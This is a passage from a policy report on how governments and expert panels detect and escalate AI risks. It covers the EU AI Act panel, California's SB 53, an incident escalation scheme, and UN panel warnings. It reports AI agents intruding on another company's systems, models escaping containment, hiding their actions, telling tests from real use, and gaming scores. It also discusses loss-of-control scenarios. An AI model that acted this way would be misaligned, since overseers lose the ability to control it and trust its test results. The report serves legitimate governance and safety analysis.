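Panel members may need a company's internal documents to find out whether a suspicion is justified. The member in charge of a task can ask the AI Office to obtain them if at least a third of the panel agrees. That is 20 votes, compared with 31 for an alert. The lower threshold is sensible because a request based on a mistaken suspicion does much less damage than an alert based on one. The office can refuse a request it considers unnecessary or disproportionate, but it has to say why. Only the member in charge and at most two colleagues may see the documents, so most of those voting on an alert might have to rely on what these members can tell them.

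The Commission's published accounts of the panel's work up to late November 2026 mention no qualified alert. An alert could have stayed private, since alerts are not among the documents that the regulation requires the panel's secretariat to publish.

The panel has also influenced enforcement through requests for information. The European Commission called a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. According to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the experts then contributed questions to formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. The office did not need an alert to send these requests. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways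 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests to AI companies on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers.

The reach of those powers is less clear. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a company's test environment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who want the Commission to be ready to escalate from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check companies' claims itself, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about their own models.

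### Incident reports in California and New York

California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. They normally have 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Anterola and colleagues note that both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

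These numbers are clear, but they refer to disasters. Most conditions for a critical safety incident under SB 53 also require harm to have already happened. If thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, the theft counts only if it leads to harm such as an injury or a death. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

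SB 53 also imposes duties that don't depend on harm. Large developers must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. These duties follow a release or a timetable, so a worrying discovery does not by itself trigger them.

### Ten incidents put through one escalation scheme

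*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tests it on ten incidents. The scheme draws on the rules for disease outbreaks and for computer failures at banks.

The scheme has eight criteria, which assessors apply in order. They first discard an incident if AI did not contribute to it or it falls outside the scheme's scope. They escalate it at once if a model has helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has stolen a model's weights, or if the developer has lost control, even if nobody has been harmed. Otherwise, they check whether it belongs to a group of incidents with the same cause, how severe the harm is on a five-level scale, whether it crosses borders and whether it is irreversible. The last criterion covers near misses that reveal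 a wider weakness.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored cyber-espionage; deepfake images made without consent; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian-funded influence campaigns; the poisoning of AI training data |
| Alert (2) | A database left exposed on a platform for AI agents; an autonomous agent that worked against its intended goals |
| Discard (3) | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military targeting with AI; a company's failure to pass on a credible sign of danger |

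Help from an AI system with a weapon like ricin leads to immediate escalation. The ricin plot was discarded, which implies that the assessors did not find that an AI system had clearly given such help.

The test shows where the rules are hard to apply, but it does not measure their accuracy. The researchers were assessing their own scheme, and no independent panel had decided which incidents deserved escalation, whereas one had done so when officials tested WHO's notification rules. Two of the escalations also depended on a generous reading, because the deepfakes and the psychological harm each reached level 3 in several categories but did not meet the scale's definition of level 4 in any. The assessors escalated them after judging the harm as a whole.

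Gomez and colleagues identify four design faults in existing rules, including SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. One is that many triggers require confirmed harm. A developer may see its model help someone work on a weapon but have no way of knowing what that person does next. Outbreak rules avoid this problem by requiring even a single case of smallpox to be reported.

Rules are also flawed because they assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 deepfake images an hour without the consent of the people shown. Each image might score 2 or 3 for severity, but the researchers rated millions of them together at 4 or 5. EU rules already require financial firms to assess computer failures with the same cause together.

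Some triggers are also impossible to apply in practice. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but a developer would first have to work out which laws these are and how a breach would appear in its data. SB 53's thresholds are easy to measure but so high that they miss moderate harm. The rules for financial firms are in between, with limits such as 100,000 affected clients or a failure that lasts more than 24 hours.

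The remaining fault is that the rules are written for incidents with a beginning and an end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Treating this as an incident would keep a regulator on constant alert, but excluding it would hide the problem. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect a certain level of fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed it. A regulator could likewise raise the alarm if the share of users showing these signs rose from 0.07% to 0.1%, but companies would first have to agree on what to count.

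### A sign of danger without any known harm

Suppose a company with a policy like Anthropic's tests an unreleased model on 40 volunteers with basic scientific training. Each must plan one difficult step in producing a dangerous virus. Nine of the 20 who can use the model succeed, compared with three of the 20 who have only a search engine. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 8% of the time. This falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but it is a reason to suspect that the model helps.

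Now suppose the company releases the model anyway, and its monitoring staff later find that a real user has received the same kind of help. Nobody knows who the user is or whether anyone has been harmed.

| Trigger | Test before release | Real user after release |
|---|---|---|
| The company's weapons threshold | The company has to judge whether one step amounts to significant help | The same judgement, with stronger evidence |
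| The company's published risk analysis | No deadline yet | Due on release, if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones |
| EU qualified alert | Doubtful, because the model is not yet on the market | Possible, if the panel finds out and 31 members agree |
| Serious incident under the EU's AI Act | No | No, because there is no known harm |
| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | No | No, for the same reason |
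| The scheme by Gomez and colleagues | No, because it covers incidents in actual use | Immediate escalation |

Before release, the test result triggers no action outside the company. Even Anthropic's 30-day deadline for models in internal use would not apply, because it covers sabotage and automated research but not weapons. The EU panel's standard of proof is low enough for it to act on the result, but it would first have to hear about it. After release, the only trigger in the table that would certainly be met is in a scheme that no government has adopted. SB 53 and the company's own policy would probably lead the company to publish some of the facts eventually, in a summary it writes itself.

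A company can still warn a government privately, as Anthropic and OpenAI did before their December 2026 *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. In it, they wrote that they had restricted access to weaknesses found in their research and that these weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Private notice gives officials time to respond before attackers learn of a danger, but other governments and outside experts cannot judge how serious the danger is.

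## What expert panels have warned about AI so far

A company can warn one government in private, but most governments learn about dangerous AI capabilities only from what experts publish. The International AI Safety Report and the UN's AI panel now assess these dangers for all governments. In September 2026, the UN panel issued its first warning about a specific incident.

### A report that belongs to its chair

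Governments commissioned the first group's work in November 2023, at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The group's chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner. It published the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) about six months later, and the first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) the following January. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) notes that 96 experts contributed to the first edition, but criticises it for dealing mainly with technical ways to reduce risk. The second edition is less open to this criticism because it also covers company incentives, legal liability and society's ability to recover from harm.

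*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on risks from the most capable general-purpose AI. It leaves out subjects such as copyright and bias, and it recommends no policies. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text, and a writing team of more than 30 people had full discretion over the content. Advisers nominated by about 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN gave only technical feedback, which the writers could reject. AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also commented on drafts.

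Nobody outside the team has a veto, so no government or company can insist on softer wording, but no government has agreed to the findings either. The list of governments that nominated advisers includes China but not the United States, where developers produced almost two-thirds of the notable AI models of 2024.

In the *First Key Update* (October 2025), Bengio explained that the group would issue shorter reports between its yearly editions because important changes in AI can happen within months or sometimes weeks. The *Second Key Update* (November 2025) dealt with safeguards.

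The February 2026 edition has aged quickly too. It covers evidence published before December 2025, when leading systems succeeded about 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert 30 minutes. The length of tasks they could complete at that success rate was doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would reach eight hours around early 2028. By late 2026, leading models already often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though not necessarily 80% of the time.

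### "Some experts" and "others"

The introduction to the 2026 edition does not define a scale of probability words like the IPCC's. Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion "varies greatly" on loss of control, the most disputed risk. They define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Some experts find this implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given its potential severity.

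They also explain why the experts disagree. Loss of control would require AI systems that can undermine human control, tend to do so, and are deployed where they can do harm. Experts have different expectations about each of these conditions. This explanation is more useful than just saying that opinions differ, because readers can see what evidence might settle the argument. But readers can't tell from "some" and "others" whether one expert in ten or nine in ten found loss of control implausible.

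The report includes numerical forecasts where other researchers have collected them. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", who are generalists with strong forecasting records. A government that would take a precaution at 10% would act on the first figure but not the second. Researchers can later check these forecasts against what happened.

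Bengio and colleagues' report includes four OECD scenarios for AI in 2030. In the first, progress stalls, and in the last, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. They consider all four plausible but give no probabilities, so a government can plan for each scenario but cannot tell how much to spend on it.

They were more definite about the present. In February they wrote that current systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities but could not cause a loss of control, partly because the systems could not yet work on their own for long enough.

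### The UN panel and its consensus

The UN General Assembly created its AI panel in August 2025 and appointed the 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, co-chair the panel. Members serve in a personal capacity, and military uses of AI are outside their mandate. The UN does not review or approve their findings, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line.

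The two groups overlap, so when they reach the same conclusion, their findings are not fully independent. Bengio is a member of the UN panel, and so are Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, two senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. The UN page for the report gives its central warning as "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". The report covers seven fields, including agriculture, jobs and child safety, so catastrophic risk is only one of its subjects.

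The United Nations panel, whose mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, states in the executive summary that reliable methods of keeping control over highly autonomous AI "are lacking", and that weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Other scientists can check the first claim against published research because it describes the present. The second claim does not include an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. People who disagree about that likelihood can still agree that a safeguard is missing, which may be why the panel, which works by broad consensus, made safeguards its main warning.

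The next annual report is due in time for a second meeting of governments in May 2027. Until then, the panel can issue thematic briefs on urgent subjects.

### A warning drawn from one incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing intruded on the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Agents are AI systems that can plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. About two months later, on 21 September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel treated the incident as an unusually clear warning, from outside the laboratory, of one way people could lose control of AI.

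The brief separates what happened from what might happen later. Its claims fall into three groups.

| Kind of claim | What the panel wrote | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Agents intruded on the systems, and no human directed the individual steps | Disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR |
| Explanation | Training can produce goals that conflict with what people intended, and greater capability can help such systems find loopholes and hide their actions | The incident and wider research |
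| Possible future | The same mechanisms could lead to more serious risks in more capable agents | Extrapolation |

In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that the three conditions for loss of control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". He and his colleagues had set out much the same conditions in February, before the incident, which makes this explanation more convincing than one invented afterwards. However, the intrusion required far less ability than the severe cases they described in February.

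The definition had also changed. The September brief defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, so the incident could count as a temporary loss of control. It was not one under the February definition, because people stopped the agents without extreme cost. Someone who compares the two documents might think the danger grew more in seven months than it did.

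A single incident shows that something can happen, but not how often. One intrusion would suggest a rate of about 10% if AI companies had run ten comparable tests, but about 0.01% if they had run 10,000. Only the companies could say how many tests they ran. The panel points out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

The swine flu affair of 1976 also began with one outbreak and a theory that experts trusted too much. The AI panel was more careful. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty as evidence that AI agents will remain controllable.

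### No odds and no recommendations

The panel gave no estimate of how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and wrote that no reliable estimate exists. This is honest and follows Kent's advice for events whose odds nobody can judge. The panel still concluded that "risk management requires far greater attention and resources" because the events could be so severe, as Wright (2026) reports in *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns*. That conclusion also requires the probability to be high enough to justify the cost, which the panel implicitly assumed. This is a modest assumption for inexpensive measures. The panel could also have given odds for something narrower, such as a similar intrusion at another company within a year.

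The panel may not prescribe policy, so it reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, not recommendations. Wright mistakenly reported that the panel had "called for" legal protection for whistleblowers, monitoring of agents by other AI systems, and ways to shut an agent down in an emergency. A reader might reasonably make the same mistake, since remedies published with a warning look like advice.

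The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version". Updated versions will appear at the same web address, with the earlier ones listed below. Releasing the brief unedited let the panel publish while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. Listing every version also lets it correct errors openly, as WHO did when it withdrew its report of an Ebola case in Kinshasa. But journalists write about the first version and seldom return to the later ones.

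The press release is blunter than the passages commentators have quoted from the brief. In one, the panel wrote that no method of aligning or controlling AI is known to work perfectly, so developers need several layers of protection. According to the release, "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which suggests that safeguards are failing, not just imperfect. Wright's headline also used the word "unravelling".

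### Misaligned agents or a careless company

Two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had misread the incident. They asked why the panel chose this case for its first brief, and why it treated the incident as a problem with agents when it could have been an ordinary failure of security and oversight. In their view, the system did what its developers had built it to do. The developers had given the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules, so a harmful shortcut became the logical route.

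Tucker and colleagues also object to the brief's language. The panel explained that it used words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour, without implying a human-like mind. But it then compared the agents' written reasoning to "motivated reasoning" in people, and described agents as having "willingly" risked their reward for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues reply that the agents' written reasoning shows only what output is plausible given the training data and the prompt, so nobody should read intentions into it.

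Tucker and colleagues' third complaint is about the remedy. The panel discussed making companies pay for the harm they cause, but noted that it can be hard to prove causation, define reasonable care or recover losses too large for one firm to pay. The critics think corporate liability already gives governments enough grounds to act, without relying on disputed claims about catastrophe. They accuse AI companies of presenting the results of poor testing as startling machine behaviour, which also makes their products seem more powerful. They also criticise the panel's own lack of transparency.

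OpenAI's account supports part of this criticism. According to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company saw signs of trouble in late May but let the evaluation continue. Escalation therefore failed after someone had noticed the signs.

However, the panel also acknowledged the company's part. In its press release, it described the "immediate lesson" as a neglect of basic cybersecurity. The disagreement is over whether better security would be enough. If agents behave like this only in badly designed tests, Tucker and colleagues are right, and ordinary engineering and liability should solve most of the problem. If agents still do so when they have clear rules and legitimate ways to succeed, the problem is at least partly how companies train them. One incident in one company's tests cannot settle this, but further experiments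 could.

The criticism of the language is fair, because a panel that says it is not attributing human motives to AI should not then do so. But the danger remains, because an agent that breaks rules and hides it is hard to supervise whether or not it has anything like an intention. Relying on liability also has limits, since courts usually act after the harm, and a company cannot pay for a loss much larger than its assets.

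### How loudly to warn

The panel's members also had to decide on their tone. At an event in New York on the day the brief came out, a reporter asked about a former Anthropic employee's claim that the people building AI thought it "could kill us all" within the decade. Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). Barral wanted investment in science that separates what researchers know from what they do not.

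Both co-chairs largely agreed. Ressa complained that people treat AI risk as either the end of the world or unimportant, when the truth is "far more nuanced". Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, which experts still disagree about. He added that the trouble with shouting is that "someone else can also shout very loudly".

These remarks were a response to the apocalyptic statements, not to Tucker and colleagues, whose article appeared later. They also show how hard it is for a panel to control its message. On a single day, the panel gave journalists material for two accurate headlines, one about safeguards "unraveling" and another about experts warning against alarm. Barral works for a company that the panel's findings affect, but a co-chair with no such employer made nearly the same point.

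### What governments have done with the warnings

Ministers have been readier to welcome the Safety Report than to commit to anything in it. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, called it an essential tool for policymakers. In another foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, highlighted capability thresholds and companies' "if-then" commitments, which state in advance what a company will do if a model becomes dangerous. Vaishnaw also tied safety to fair access to computing power and data, a higher priority for many poorer countries. At a summit in India that month, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and the head of the UK's AI Security Institute discussed the report with Bengio, according to dig.watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

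The UN brief also reached senior officials. Two days after its publication, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. The brief's effect on policy is less clear. The EU sent its first formal requests to AI companies before the brief came out, and the incidents alone were reason enough for the EU panel to hold its special meeting in October.

Neither group can require a government to reply. Even an "act or explain" rule like the ESRB's would not help, because the two groups make no recommendations for a government to accept or reject.

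### Whether rules should wait for stronger evidence

These arguments reflect a wider dispute about how much evidence should come before regulation. The two groups describe the evidence dilemma differently. Bengio and colleagues warn both that acting early may entrench rules that do not work and that waiting may leave society exposed. In its summary, the UN panel mentions only the danger of acting too late.

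In 2024, Rishi Bommasani, Arvind Narayanan and other researchers called for AI policy based on a scientific understanding of the risks. They wanted governments to ask how much danger AI adds beyond existing tools, such as search engines. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a similar reason that year for vetoing SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety measures from developers of the largest models. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems can do.

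Some rules, including the EU's, apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by having it do more computation when it answers, which such a threshold may not capture. Test results can exaggerate a danger, since a model that scores 90% on a programming test may not be able to build working software. Restricting a useful system deprives people of its benefits, even if nobody measures the loss.

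In a 2025 paper, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that setting too high a standard of evidence for regulation favours delay. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research for decades while their products kept causing harm. Casper and colleagues argued that regulation should first aim to produce the missing evidence.

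This argument is especially strong for AI because the companies that would face regulation hold much of the evidence. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose and how their models performed in internal tests, but often keep this private. A company that publishes a worrying result may also lose ground to a competitor that does not, so a government that waits for proof is relying on companies with little reason to supply it.

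Waiting may not produce clear evidence. AI models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and some find loopholes that give them high scores without doing the task. Reassuring test results are therefore weaker evidence than they used to be.

In 2025, several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, although nobody had shown that they would. However, adding safeguards to a product costs much less than withdrawing it, so this is not a precedent for a ban.

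Bommasani and Casper both belonged to the writing group for the 2026 Safety Report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. That helps explain why the report sets out both sides of the dilemma and endorses neither. Wright notes, however, that Bengio has personally urged the AI industry to adopt the precautionary principle, a recommendation that the UN panel Bengio co-chairs may not make.

The two camps are closer to agreement on rules that generate evidence. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which imposes reporting duties. Bengio and colleagues list similar measures in China, the EU and the United States, including safety tests and protection for whistleblowers. The camps still disagree mostly about rules that would stop or restrict a model. Anyone who wants more evidence before such a rule should be able to say what result would be enough, who will produce it and by when. Otherwise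 the request has no end date and is hard to distinguish in practice from opposition to the rule.
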